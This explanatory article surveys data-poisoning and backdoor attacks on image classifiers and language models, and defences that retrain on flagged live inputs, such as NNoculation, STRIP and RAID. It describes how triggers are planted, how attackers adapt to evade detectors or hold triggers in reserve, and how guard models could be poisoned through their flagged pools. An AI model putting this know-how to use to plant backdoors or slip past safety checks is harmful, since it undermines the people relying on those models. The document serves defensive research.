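# Two-phase defences against data poisoning that retrain on flagged inputs

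## What data poisoning is, and why a defence would retrain on suspicious inputs

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through the examples it learns from. A traffic-sign classifier, for instance, learns from thousands of correctly labelled photographs. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its answers agree with the labels. An attacker who adds chosen photographs to that collection can make the finished classifier err as the attacker wants. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, distinguishes between poisoning that degrades a model on nearly every input, poisoning that changes the answer on a few chosen inputs, and backdoor poisoning. A backdoor is a learned fault that appears only when an input contains a trigger, which is a feature the attacker chose.

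Some defences against data poisoning work in two phases. In the offline phase, the defender trains, cleans or repairs a model before putting it to use. In the online phase, a detector, a person or a later check flags live inputs as suspicious, and the defender retrains the model on them. Retraining on flagged inputs can teach the model about attacks that nobody foresaw, but it also lets the people who send those inputs influence the model's next version.

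### A stop sign with a sticker

The standard example of a backdoor comes from *BadNets*, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017). They started with a neural network that sorted US traffic signs into stop, speed-limit and warning signs, and a dataset of 8,612 images. They copied training images, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto the stop signs in the copies, changed the label from "stop" to "speed limit", and trained the network on the originals and the copies together.

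The resulting network classified 89.3% of ordinary images correctly, against 90.0% for one trained on clean data. It labelled 90.3% of stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. That rate was slightly higher when the trigger was a small picture of a bomb (94.2%) or a flower (93.7%). Gu and colleagues then stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

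With the yellow-square backdoor, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, a drop that the averages obscure. A careful buyer with a clean network for comparison might have noticed it, but buyers rarely have one, and the drop would not have shown that a sticker was the cause. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the network that became active only when the trigger was in the picture, which helps explain why the backdoor had little effect on how the network read ordinary signs.

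*Deep Learning Backdoors* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) defines a backdoor formally. Let F be the honest model, T a function that adds the trigger to an input, and R the answer the attacker wants. The attacker looks for a model G such that G(x) = F(x) for every input x without the trigger, and G(T(x)) = R. Real backdoors only approximate this, as the 90.3% shows. T can paste a patch onto the image, but it can also apply a colour filter to the whole image, which leaves no sticker to look for.

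Language models can learn backdoors too. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on text that included a few documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 of these documents, but with 250 every model learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

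### Who trained the model

A defender's options against the sticker depend on the threat model, which is the set of assumptions about what the attacker controls and what the defender has.

When the defender trains the classifier on photographs from the web or from contractors, any poisoned images are in the defender's collection, so the defender can search for them before training. *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) describes the result of this search as two datasets, one cleaned and one suspicious.

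A defender who receives a finished model from an untrusted party is worse off, because the seller or uploader ran the training and the defender has no training images to search for poison. The defender has only the network and a clean validation set, which is a small set of trusted, correctly labelled examples. In the usual acceptance test, as Gu and colleagues write it, the buyer accepts the model if its accuracy on the validation set is at least some value a*. A backdoored network can pass this test because no stop sign in the validation set has the yellow square that triggers the backdoor.

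*NNoculation* (Veldanda, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses "data poisoning" only for the case where the defender trains the model, and treats a model bought already trained as the harder problem. The term fits both cases, because the seller also plants the fault with poisoned examples. Anyone comparing two defences should check which case each assumes, because a method that filters the training set cannot help a buyer who never saw that set.

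The buyer also can't count on ordinary retraining to remove the fault. In another experiment, Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of a backdoored US network on clean Swedish signs and left the earlier, pattern-detecting layers unchanged, as was common practice. The new network got 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs right but only 61.6% of those with the trigger. For a network retrained from a clean US network, the figures were 72.7% and 70.2%.

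### Four measures

The classifier's clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that it classifies correctly. Its attack success rate is the share of inputs carrying the trigger that it misclassifies in the way the attacker chose. For the detector that flags inputs, the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it marks as harmful, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful inputs that it lets through.

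Suppose a car's camera takes 10,000 images, and 100 of them show a stop sign with the yellow square.

| | Ordinary images | Stop signs with the sticker |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 9,900 | 100 |
| Classifier gives the correct label | 8,910 | 8 |
| Classifier answers "speed limit" to a stop sign | not counted | 90 |
| Detector flags the image | 297 | 80 |
| Detector lets the image through | 9,603 | 20 |

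Clean accuracy is 8,910 out of 9,900, or 90%. The attack success rate is 90 out of 100, also 90%. The false positive rate is 297 out of 9,900, or 3%, and the false negative rate is 20 out of 100, or 20%.

Although the detector's false positive rate is only 3%, 297 of the 377 images it flags, nearly four in five, are harmless. Attacks are usually rare, so even a good detector can flag mostly harmless inputs, and a defender who retrained as though every flagged image were an attack would be training the model mainly on the detector's mistakes. The table also shows why a published attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to the model alone or to the model and detector together. The classifier alone reads 90 stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs, but if the car ignores the classifier's answer on every flagged image, at most 20 of those misreadings get through.

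The definitions also differ between fields. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and defined clean accuracy as the share of texts without the trigger in which the model did not switch. This measures whether the backdoor fires by accident, but not the quality of the text.

### The loop

With the traffic signs, a two-phase defence goes round like this.

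1. Train. The defender trains the sign classifier, or repairs one that came from outside, and measures its clean accuracy on the validation set.
2. Deploy. The classifier starts to read live images, with some means of noticing suspicious ones beside it.
3. Flag. A detector marks an image as unusual, a driver reports a missed stop, or a map shows a stop sign where the classifier saw a speed limit.
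4. Store. The image goes into the flagged pool, the collection of flagged inputs from which the defender will make the next training data. The defender waits until the pool is large enough to learn from.
5. Label. Someone or something assigns the correct answer, in this case "stop".
6. Retrain. The classifier trains on the labelled images together with clean ones, so that it learns to disregard the yellow square without forgetting what ordinary signs look like.
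7. Redeploy. The defender measures the new classifier, puts it in place of the old one and goes back to flagging.

Most of the difficulty is in the labelling. If the defender copies the label from the classifier's own output, the stickered stop sign enters the training set as "speed limit", and retraining strengthens the backdoor it was supposed to remove. People can label the pool by hand, but this takes work. Alternatively, the defender can learn from the pool what the trigger looks like and add it to validation images whose labels are already known, as Veldanda and colleagues did.

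Errors can also carry over from one round to the next. If flagging depends partly on the classifier, a bad update changes both the classifier's answers and which inputs are flagged in the next round.

### What a flag is for

A defender can block a flagged input, discard it, or learn from it, and papers on detection do not always specify which. Blocking an input means not acting on the classifier's answer, so a car slows down or a mail filter holds the message back, but the model doesn't change. Discarding it means leaving it out of any future training set. Learning from it means adding it to the training set with a corrected label. A defender can do more than one of these with the same input, such as blocking it at first and training on it a week later.

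The harm from a mistaken flag depends on what the defence does with the flagged image. Blocking it spoils one decision. Discarding it shrinks the training set slightly, which matters only if the discarded images have something in common, such as snow on the sign. Retraining on it with the wrong label can affect decisions about every later image that resembles it. A detector that is good enough for blocking may therefore be too inaccurate for retraining.

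Retraining on flagged inputs differs from retraining on everything that was not flagged, though both are called retraining on live data. Systems that retrain on unflagged inputs treat them as normal and use them to keep up with gradual change. NIST gives the example of detectors for attacks on industrial plants, which operators often retrain on data from the running plant because the sensor signals drift. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during the retraining so that a later real attack looks normal. The attacker has to avoid the alarm to corrupt this kind of update, but has to trigger it to corrupt a system that learns from flagged inputs, using inputs that will mislead it in training. The detector's false negative rate is therefore the greater concern for the plant, while a system that learns from flagged inputs depends more on what those inputs contain and who labels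 them.

### Repairing the model or updating the detector

In the traffic-sign loop, attackers target the same classifier that retraining changes. Many other loops leave the protected system unchanged and update a detector in front of it. For example, a worm filter screens internet traffic to a server with flawed software, and new signatures update the filter without fixing the flaw. Similarly, a guard model is a classifier that screens a language model's prompts or answers. It mainly defends against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to give harmful help it was trained to refuse. A jailbreak can work without any data poisoning, but poisoning becomes possible once the guard is trained on jailbreaks it has encountered.

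*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) surveys related systems and suggests that current guard models differ mostly in which inputs they use to adapt. Some change no parameters and only rewrite detection rules or compare new prompts against a memory of past attacks. Among those that retrain the guard, AdaptiveGuard adapts only when an input looks unlike ordinary traffic, so harmful prompts that look ordinary may never reach its training data. Another, Lattice, uses an outside classifier to find gaps, so it misses whatever that classifier misses.

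Loops of this sort began in computer security. *Polygraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2005) described a generator of worm signatures that worked from a pool of suspicious network traffic and a pool of innocent traffic. *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006) showed that a worm could corrupt the suspicious pool by sending decoys along with itself. NIST counts this decoy attack as the first known poisoning attack, and dates the first on spam filters to 2008. Backdoors in neural networks followed in 2017 with the stop sign example, and in 2020 Veldanda and colleagues introduced what they believed to be the first defence to combine offline repair with learning from live triggers. The approach reached guard models in 2024, when *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues) retrained a guard on machine-written variants of a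 few observed jailbreaks. Companies including the AI developer Anthropic now use that method in production, according to *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026).

### The case for the loop, and the case against it

To use a backdoor, an attacker has to include the trigger in an input. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs at the time of use. Before deployment, a buyer with a suspect network has to guess the trigger from an enormous range of stickers, colours, positions and filters. Defences that narrow the search by assuming a small patch fail when the attacker picks something else. Once the attack begins, the trigger appears in some of the images the network receives. Veldanda and colleagues argue that the search becomes far smaller if the defender can pick out even a fraction of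 the images that contain it.

A similar argument applies to guard models. Peng and colleagues point out that attackers have publicly broken even strong fixed defences within hours of release. They propose watching for new jailbreaks and responding quickly instead of trying to stop them all in advance. Their approach relies on the provider being able to recognise a harmful answer afterwards, when there is time for a slower check or a human reader.

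A defence that retrains on suspicious inputs can learn a trigger only after the attacker has used it and something has flagged the image. That is too late if the attacker only wanted the model to miss one stop sign. The defence also can't learn a trigger the attacker is holding in reserve. Poisoning that makes a model worse overall has no trigger to learn, although ordinary accuracy checks usually expose it.

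Retraining on flagged inputs lets an attacker write part of the next training set. Anyone who can send an input that gets flagged can add an example to the pool, and Huang and colleagues report that attackers can get poisoned samples into a guard model's training data this way. Careful labelling helps but does not rule out poisoning. NIST describes clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker chooses the examples and someone else labels them. Malware collections are exposed to it because anyone may submit a file, which antivirus tools then label.

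A few poisoned examples may still do harm among many good ones. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. The same was true when they fine-tuned language models that had already been trained, which is closer to what a retraining loop does. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors. They did not test guard models or image classifiers, so their figure of 250 poisoned examples does not carry over to those systems. Still, the result makes it unwise to judge a flagged pool only by its percentage of poison.

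A detector trained once on trusted data and never updated gives an attacker no chance to poison it through retraining, but it will keep missing whatever it missed at first. Retraining on flagged inputs can correct those misses, though it also lets strangers add to a training set that may have been clean until then.

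## Repairing a backdoored image classifier before and after deployment

NNoculation, a defence by Veldanda and colleagues, helps the buyer of a finished image classifier repair it both before and after deployment. The buyer has the network, a small clean validation set and, after deployment, access to every live image. The method assumes that computing time is available and that good labelled images are scarce.

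The main tests used eight backdoored networks. Some recognised the faces of 1,283 people, with sunglasses or red lipstick as the trigger. Others classified German traffic signs, with a Post-it note in varying positions or a colour filter over the whole picture as the trigger. In a network for small photographs of objects, the backdoor activated only when the picture contained both a yellow triangle and a red square. A network for handwritten digits output the next digit up whenever the image contained a certain pattern. The last two were face networks with three triggers each.

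### Retraining on noisy images

Further training on clean images does little to remove a backdoor, because clean images never trigger it and so it causes no errors for training to correct. When Veldanda and colleagues retrained the sunglasses network this way, the attack success rate fell only from 99.98% to 98.14%.

NNoculation's offline phase adds noisy copies of the validation images to that retraining, with random values replacing between 10% and 60% of the pixels and the labels unchanged. The noise hides random parts of the picture rather than imitating a particular trigger, so the network has to rely on whatever is still visible of the face or the sign. The retraining also uses a high learning rate, which means each training step makes larger changes to the numbers inside the network. This moves the network further from the state the attacker left it in, but may make it less accurate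 on ordinary images.

On the sunglasses network, noise alone cut the attack success rate to 71.71% and a high learning rate alone cut it to 75.29%. Using both cut it to 35.22%. The combination also worked best on the Post-it network, but on the lipstick network noise alone did slightly better (24.3%, against 32.34% for both).

### Choosing the learning rate and the amount of noise

The defender can't pick these settings by measuring attack success, because that would take images with the trigger in them. NNoculation sets a limit on the loss of clean accuracy instead, and retrains as aggressively as the limit allows. The defender trains one network for every combination of settings, which is called a grid search, and then chooses in three steps:

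1. Drop every network whose clean accuracy is more than 3 percentage points below the original's.
2. Of those left, keep the ones with the highest learning rate.
3. Of those, take the one with the most noise.

The next table gives the clean accuracies, in per cent, from the search on the traffic-sign network with the colour-filter trigger. The original network scored 91.34%, so the floor was 88.34%. Networks above the floor are in bold.

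| Learning rate | 10% noise | 20% noise | 30% noise | 40% noise | 50% noise | 60% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | **92.55** | **93.30** | **93.39** | **92.09** | **92.46** | **93.58** |
| 0.003 | 86.79 | 88.27 | **88.46** | **90.41** | **89.02** | **88.46** |
| 0.004 | 85.30 | 87.53 | 85.30 | 86.04 | 87.06 | **88.46** |
| 0.005 | 81.86 | 80.00 | 87.72 | 81.39 | 82.13 | 86.13 |
| 0.006 | 83.90 | 81.48 | 83.72 | 82.41 | 83.62 | 84.65 |

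The highest learning rate at which any network stays above the floor is 0.004, four times the rate the attacker used in training. Only the network with 60% noise passes at that rate, so the defender chooses it. On the test images, the attack success rate fell from 90.06% to 3.28%, and clean accuracy fell from 95.08% to 93.26%.

The chosen network cleared the floor by only 0.12 points, and the figures in its row rise and fall without much order, so a second run of the search might well end on different settings. The defender also finishes the offline phase without knowing how much of the backdoor is left, because the procedure never measures it. In these tests, 3% was left with the colour filter and 35% with the sunglasses.

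### Running the two networks side by side

The defender deploys the original network alongside the repaired one, and both classify every live image. The system returns the repaired network's answer. If the two networks disagree, it also adds the image to the flagged pool.

Under this rule, the system always returns the repaired network's answer and uses the original network only as a detector. The original still responds to the trigger nearly every time, so it usually gives a person in sunglasses the attacker's chosen name while the repaired network gives a different one. When the trigger fools both networks, they agree on the wrong name and the image is not flagged. A better offline repair makes this less common, so more of the triggered images end up in the pool.

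Ordinary images also get into the pool. The two networks have slightly different clean accuracies and make different mistakes, and each resulting disagreement looks the same as an attack.

Veldanda and colleagues suggest that the online phase can follow any offline repair, even one that hardly reduces attack success. Their figures only partly support this. Ordinary retraining left the Post-it backdoor's attack success at 98.34%, and the online phase lowered it only to 74.54%. After any of the stronger offline repairs, the online phase lowered it to 0%. For the sunglasses backdoor, the online phase lowered attack success to 4.82% even after ordinary retraining, though clean accuracy dropped to 85.09%.

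### Learning the trigger from 200 flagged images

Once the pool holds 200 images, the defender uses them to train a CycleGAN, a model that translates images from one collection into the style of another. It builds on the generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. Training the two against each other improves both. A CycleGAN has one generator and one discriminator for each of the two directions of translation.

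NNoculation trains two generators on 500 clean validation images and the pool of flagged images. G turns a clean image into one that could pass for a flagged image, and F turns a flagged image into a clean-looking one. Training also penalises any difference between a clean image x and F(G(x)), the result of applying G and then F. Without this penalty, if the trigger is a pair of sunglasses, G could ignore its input and produce any convincing face in sunglasses. The penalty pushes G to preserve the original face so that F can reconstruct it, and the easiest way to do that is to keep the face and add the sunglasses.

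A CycleGAN is useful here because it doesn't need matched pairs of images. The defender has photographs of some people with sunglasses and other people without, but no photograph in both versions.

Veldanda and colleagues first tried a simpler method, averaging the flagged images and subtracting the average clean image. That recovers a sticker that is always in the same place, but it worked poorly for triggers that move. The CycleGAN's copies of the triggers were recognisable but not exact. A pool of 1,000 images gave closer copies, but the retraining worked without them.

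### Where the labels come from

The defender now runs the clean validation images through G, which adds an imitation of the trigger to each one. Each image keeps its original label. For example, a photograph of a person becomes a photograph of that person in sunglasses, still labelled with the right name. The defender retrains both networks on these images and the clean ones.

The flagged images never enter the classifier's training set, so nobody has to label them. Every label used in retraining comes from the clean validation set, not from either network's output on the flagged images, so the attacker's label can't get back into training. A harmless image flagged by mistake also does limited damage, since it can only make what G learns about the trigger less accurate.

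However, the labels stay correct only if G doesn't change the subject of the picture. A CycleGAN learns whatever differences separate its two collections of images, and the trigger may not be the only one. If an attacker put stickers only on stop signs, the pool would consist largely of stop signs, and G might learn to make other signs look like stop signs as well as to add the sticker. A yield sign altered to look like a stop sign would then be used for training with the label "yield". The cycle-consistency penalty discourages this but can't rule it out, so defenders should check a sample of the generated images before training on them.

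After retraining, the two networks are deployed side by side again and the pool starts to refill. If the backdoor has another trigger that the attacker has not used yet, the first inputs containing it should cause new disagreements and lead to another round of retraining.

### Results

The table gives attack success rates and clean accuracies in per cent. In these tests, 20% of live images contained the trigger. For networks with three triggers, the figures are for lipstick, eyebrow highlighter and sunglasses.

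| Network and trigger | Attack success, original | After offline repair | After online retraining | Clean accuracy, original | Clean accuracy, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fixed pattern | 95.91 | 0 | 0 | 97.76 | 96.21 |
| Objects, triangle with square | 99.90 | 4.36 | 2.31 | 87.71 | 84.14 |
| Traffic signs, Post-it note | 99.82 | 13.37 | 0 | 95.46 | 93.01 |
| Traffic signs, colour filter | 90.06 | 3.28 | 3.24 | 95.08 | 92.30 |
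| Faces, sunglasses | 99.98 | 35.22 | 0 | 97.89 | 92.03 |
| Faces, lipstick | 91.51 | 32.34 | 0 | 97.19 | 93.15 |
| Faces, three triggers, one wrong name | 92.2 / 92.2 / 100 | 36.5 / 3.1 / 0 | 1.86 / 0 / 0 | 95.84 | 92.37 |
| Faces, three triggers, three wrong names | 91.5 / 91.4 / 100 | 30 / 7.1 / 13.6 | 0 / 0 / 1.2 | 95.93 | 91.48 |

The final attack success rate was between 0% and 3.24% for every trigger. Clean accuracy fell by 3.5 points on average, and by almost 6 points on the sunglasses network. The 3-point limit applies only to the grid search, and the method doesn't cap the total accuracy loss over both phases.

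The online phase helped most with the faces and the Post-it note, where the offline repair had left between 13% and 37% of attacks working. It barely reduced attack success for the colour filter, from 3.28% to 3.24%, and clean accuracy fell by nearly another percentage point. A defender can't predict this, because the attack success rate is unknown until a trigger turns up.

Veldanda and colleagues also ran the method on a larger network for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, with a red square as the trigger. After the offline phase, the attack still succeeded 43.45% of the time, and the online phase reduced that to 0%. Clean accuracy fell from 71.88% to 68.27%. In separate tests, the method also removed a clean-label backdoor and two backdoors with invisible triggers.

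It's unclear how much of the lost accuracy comes from removing a backdoor. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) tested eight repair methods on backdoored networks and on twins that had gone through the same training without acquiring the backdoor. Seven methods also lowered the twins' accuracy, by 0.13 to 5.70 points, and the eighth severely damaged most of its twins. NNoculation was not among the eight, and its own paper tested no such twin, so part of its 3.5-point loss may be what any network would lose from hard retraining on few images. *TARE* also found that retraining raises the accuracy of a network whose original training stopped too early, which may be why NNoculation's clean-label network rose from only 89.02% to 95.34% on handwritten digits.

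### Comparison with Fine-Pruning and Neural Cleanse

Two earlier repair methods shaped the design of NNoculation. Fine-Pruning, which three of the same researchers published in 2018, is based on the assumption that a backdoor resides in neurons that clean images leave inactive. It removes those neurons and retrains the rest on clean images. In several of the eight networks, clean and triggered images activated the same neurons, so pruning reduced accuracy on clean images and retraining could not restore it. Fine-Pruning lowered clean accuracy by 3 to 9 points and still left attack success at 30.12% on the sunglasses and 42.28% on the triangle with the square, though only 1.67% on the lipstick network.

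*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) reports similarly uneven results in a comparison on a reduced version of ImageNet. Fine-Pruning almost completely removed four of six backdoors but hardly affected the other two, leaving an average attack success rate of 33.35%.

The other method, *Neural Cleanse* by Wang, Yao and colleagues, reconstructs the trigger from the network alone. For each possible answer, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the network give that answer to any image. If one answer needs an unusually small patch, that patch is probably the trigger, and the defender retrains the network on correctly labelled images that carry it. The method works badly when the real trigger is large. For the sunglasses, it produced patches that looked nothing like sunglasses. It identified the attacker's target in only two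 of the eight networks. Veldanda and colleagues supplied the target in most of the other cases, but the attack still succeeded 38.09% of the time on the sunglasses and 99.82% on the triangle with the square. The method could not handle the digit network at all, because the wrong answer there depends on the digit.

NNoculation's final results have an advantage over those of Fine-Pruning and Neural Cleanse, which never had access to a live attack, so its offline phase is the fairer comparison. Fine-Pruning reduced attack success further than the offline phase on both single-trigger face networks, but also lost more accuracy. Neural Cleanse beat the offline phase on both measures on the Post-it network, with 12.39% attack success and 95.24% clean accuracy against 13.37% and 92.9%. On the other networks, the offline phase gave a better, or at least different, balance between attack success and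 accuracy. Unlike the other two methods, NNoculation did not fail on any network, mainly because of the images it collected after deployment.

### Clean images, live attacks and computing time

The face networks came with nine validation images per person. Veldanda and colleagues repeated the sunglasses test with smaller shares of that set.

| Share of the validation set | Attack success after offline repair | Attack success after online retraining | Final clean accuracy |
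|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 35.22% | 0% | 92.03% |
| 75% | 61.73% | 2.31% | 90.05% |
| 50% | 72.29% | 11.12% | 87.60% |
| 25% | 87.37% | 33.71% | 85.58% |

With a quarter of the validation set, or about two photographs per person, the method left a third of attacks working and lowered clean accuracy by more than 12 points. It worked better on other networks. A quarter of the validation images was still enough to cut attack success to 0% on ImageNet and 3.84% on the lipstick network, though clean accuracy on the lipstick network fell to 88.41%.

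The method also needs enough attacks to learn from. On the sunglasses network, attack success after retraining fell to nearly zero once more than about 4% of live images contained the trigger, and the CycleGAN began to generate good sunglasses at around 6%. These thresholds come from one network with one trigger, and other triggers may need more or fewer examples.

Veldanda and colleagues argue that the attacker must either attack so rarely that the total harm is small or attack often enough that the defender learns the trigger. They measure harm as the attack success rate multiplied by the share of live inputs that carry the trigger. That measure doesn't fit an attacker who needs only one success. Before the first retraining, a person wearing the trigger sunglasses still had about a one in three chance of fooling the classifier.

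On a desktop computer with one graphics card, the offline phase took tens of minutes and training the CycleGAN took roughly five hours. The two networks keep classifying and flagging images during this training, which makes the delay less serious, but a newly discovered trigger can't be removed until the training finishes. Running two networks doubles the computation for each live image. This is still far less than STRIP needed in the same comparison, where that detector made 1,000 passes through the network per image.

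### Attackers who know the defence

Veldanda and colleagues tested two adaptive attackers. The first adds noise to the images when planting the backdoor, so that the network is already used to noise when the defender applies it. They rebuilt all eight networks this way. This weakened the offline repair of the object network, raising attack success after that phase from 4.36% to 25.51%. The offline repair of the sunglasses network worked better than before, leaving attack success at 19.8%. After the online phase, no reported attack success rate exceeded 3.48%. The noise also made some of the attacker's networks less accurate from the start, which makes them harder to pass off as good ones.

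The second attacker has several triggers and holds one back. On the face network with three triggers and three wrong names, the attacker first used lipstick and eyebrow highlighter, then switched to sunglasses after the defender retrained.

| | Lipstick | Eyebrow highlighter | Sunglasses | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After offline repair | 30% | 7.12% | 13.77% | 92.13% |
| After the round on lipstick and eyebrow highlighter | 0% | 0% | 6.67% | 91.51% |
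| After the round on sunglasses | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91.31% |

The second round did not bring back the first two triggers, and it lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. The sunglasses trigger had lost half its remaining effect in the first round, before anyone had worn sunglasses in front of the camera. But two rounds are few for a loop that might run for years, and small losses of accuracy could add up.

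Both attackers want their live images to trigger the backdoor, and none of the tests included an attacker who sent images meant to corrupt the flagged pool. Because the rule for entering the pool is simple and the first 200 images start the retraining, someone who can cause disagreements without showing the real trigger could decide what the CycleGAN learns. The labels would still come from the validation set, but the defender might spend five hours retraining both networks on a decoy. Veldanda and colleagues left more advanced adaptive attacks to future work.

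### Re-tests and successors

These 2021 results come from the team that invented NNoculation and cover mostly small image classifiers. No independent re-test seems to have appeared, so the method's ranking against newer defences is unknown. *SoK* (2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, finds their evaluations generally too inconsistent for fair comparison.

Later work supports parts of the design. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) also found that ordinary retraining often fails to remove the backdoor from a complete network obtained from outside, but that repeatedly raising the learning rate to a high peak can remove it with little loss of accuracy.

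There is also evidence that offline repair alone does not fully remove a backdoor. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) took networks that several methods had repaired to a low attack success rate and briefly retrained them on 1,000 images, a few of which had the trigger and the attacker's label. The backdoor came back within five passes over the data. For networks repaired by two of the best methods, the average attack success rate rose to roughly 82% and 85%. Clean networks retrained the same way did not pick up the backdoor. A few poisoned images could therefore undo an earlier repair in any system that keeps training after deployment.

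Retraining on images that contain the real trigger but have their true labels did pass the test. Min and colleagues consider this repair impractical because it requires full knowledge of the trigger. NNoculation's online phase comes close to it by learning to imitate the trigger from live attacks, but it is not yet known whether an imitation is good enough. One of the methods that failed the test also retrained on imitated triggers with true labels, although it derived the triggers from the network rather than from live images.

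Offline reconstruction has also improved, which weakens the case for waiting until an attack arrives. In *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Fu, Sarmadi and colleagues (2024) trained a small network to alter clean images as little as possible while making the suspect classifier give a chosen answer. They repeated this for every possible answer, picked the one easiest to produce, and retrained the classifier on the altered images with their true labels. On a face network with a sunglasses trigger, attack success fell from 98.53% to 0% and clean accuracy from 97.88% to 94.4%. These results are better than NNoculation's after both phases, though on a different network. Their Neural Cleanse figures for the sunglasses and moving-square triggers match those in the NNoculation paper to the second decimal, so they were probably carried over rather than measured again. *Isolate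 Trigger* (2025) also rebuilds the trigger from the model offline and retrains with corrected labels.

*Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) describes a version for text. The method groups suspicious texts by similarity, finds the words or sentence patterns they share, adds those to clean texts and retrains the model. It uses a count of over-represented words, or a sentence template, in place of the CycleGAN. The experiments did not measure how accurately the first step picked out poisoned texts, so either step could be the cause if the repair fails.

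The closest successor to NNoculation's online phase is RAID, which Fu and colleagues published in 2022 and describe again in their 2024 chapter. Some of them also worked on NNoculation. RAID leaves the backdoored classifier unchanged and trains a separate detector to reject triggered images. Two rough detectors, trained offline on clean images, collect suspicious live inputs. A filter discards the 20% that least resemble the others. A simple classifier then learns to separate the remaining inputs, all labelled "poisoned", from the clean validation images.

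In a test where half of all live images were poisoned, the sunglasses trigger's success rate fell from 99.98% to 8.96% after one RAID update and to 0.48% after four. Clean accuracy dropped by less than 0.2 percentage points, and an update took under a second. However, RAID gives no answer for an image it rejects, whereas NNoculation's repaired network can still identify the person wearing the sunglasses. A new trigger also remains almost fully effective until the next update. On a face network with three triggers, after RAID had learned only the lipstick trigger, the eyebrow highlighter trigger still succeeded 89.88% of the time and the sunglasses trigger 99.65%.

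RAID also lacks the protection that NNoculation gets from its validation labels, because every flagged input that survives the filter becomes a training example labelled "poisoned". When Fu and colleagues switched the filter off, clean accuracy on one object network fell from 88.6% to 56.63%, as the detector learned to reject ordinary pictures. The harmless images in that pool of flagged inputs were there by accident. Fu and colleagues also tested new triggers over time, but not an attacker who deliberately fills the pool with harmless-looking images.

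## Choosing which live inputs to flag

NNoculation flags inputs on which two networks disagree. Other detectors check how the answer changes when the defender alters the input or the network, whether the whole stream of inputs has shifted, or what the system did in response. Their computing requirements are hard to compare because papers on backdoor defences rarely report running time. *SoK* also found that only about 58% of these defences consider an adaptive attacker.

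### Blending the input with other images

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, trained a digit classifier to answer "7" whenever a small square appeared in the corner. When they blended an ordinary 8 with other digits, the classifier's answer varied with the digit they added. When the 8 carried the square, the answer was 7 every time. STRIP flags an input whose answer is this stable:

1. Draw N images from a clean set and blend each one with the live image.
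2. Run the blends through the network, which gives a probability yᵢ for each class i.
3. Compute the entropy of each blend, −Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ, and average over the N blends. Entropy is zero when the network is certain of one class and highest when it rates all classes equally likely.
4. Flag the live image if the average falls below a threshold.

This formula measures how unsure the network is about each blend, not whether its answers differ between blends, so a network that gave a different but confident answer to every blend would also score low.

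The defender needs only clean images to set the threshold. For a false positive rate of 1%, the defender fits a normal distribution to their entropies and sets the threshold at its first percentile. In tests on photographs of objects and on traffic signs, STRIP caught all 2,000 triggered images even at a false positive rate of 0.5%. It missed 1.85% of the digits carrying the square trigger at a false positive rate of 1%. Most tests used 100 blends per image, but ten were enough for the traffic signs. Using ten added about 6 milliseconds to a classification that took 4.6 milliseconds.

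STRIP relies on the trigger working on any image and surviving blending. Gao and colleagues built a backdoor that worked on seven kinds of object but rarely on others, and concluded that STRIP would probably miss it, because a defender without triggered examples could not set the threshold. They also trained a network to give random answers to blends containing the trigger. This hid the triggered images among the clean ones, but a defender could notice the attack because it raised the entropy of clean images above 3.0, close to the maximum of 3.3 for ten classes.

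An attacker can also weaken the backdoor on purpose. Riaz and Yu (2026), in *Low-ASR Backdoors*, trained backdoored networks on triggered images with their true labels and stopped while the trigger still worked occasionally. STRIP's signal weakened as the attack success rate fell. The attacker can still exploit such a network by testing many triggered images on a private copy and sending only one that works. NNoculation's online repair resembles this training, so STRIP's signal may also be weaker on a partly repaired network.

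STRIP did much worse in a comparison in *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which used it to screen training images rather than live ones. One of the ten classes was larger than each of the others, by a factor of 2 in one test and 100 in another. The table shows the percentage of poisoned images caught and of clean images flagged.

| Trigger | Caught, factor 2 | Clean flagged, factor 2 | Caught, factor 100 | Clean flagged, factor 100 |
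|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 90.2 | 18.9 | 49.5 | 22.4 |
| Blended pattern | 77.8 | 26.3 | 37.6 | 29.1 |
| Invisible, different in each image | 40.2 | 22.8 | 18.2 | 20.6 |
| Slight warping | 10.5 | 33.2 | 7.9 | 16.2 |
| Clean-label (Narcissus) | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

With the warping trigger, STRIP flagged clean images more often than poisoned ones, so the flagged images would contain a smaller share of attacks than the full set of inputs.

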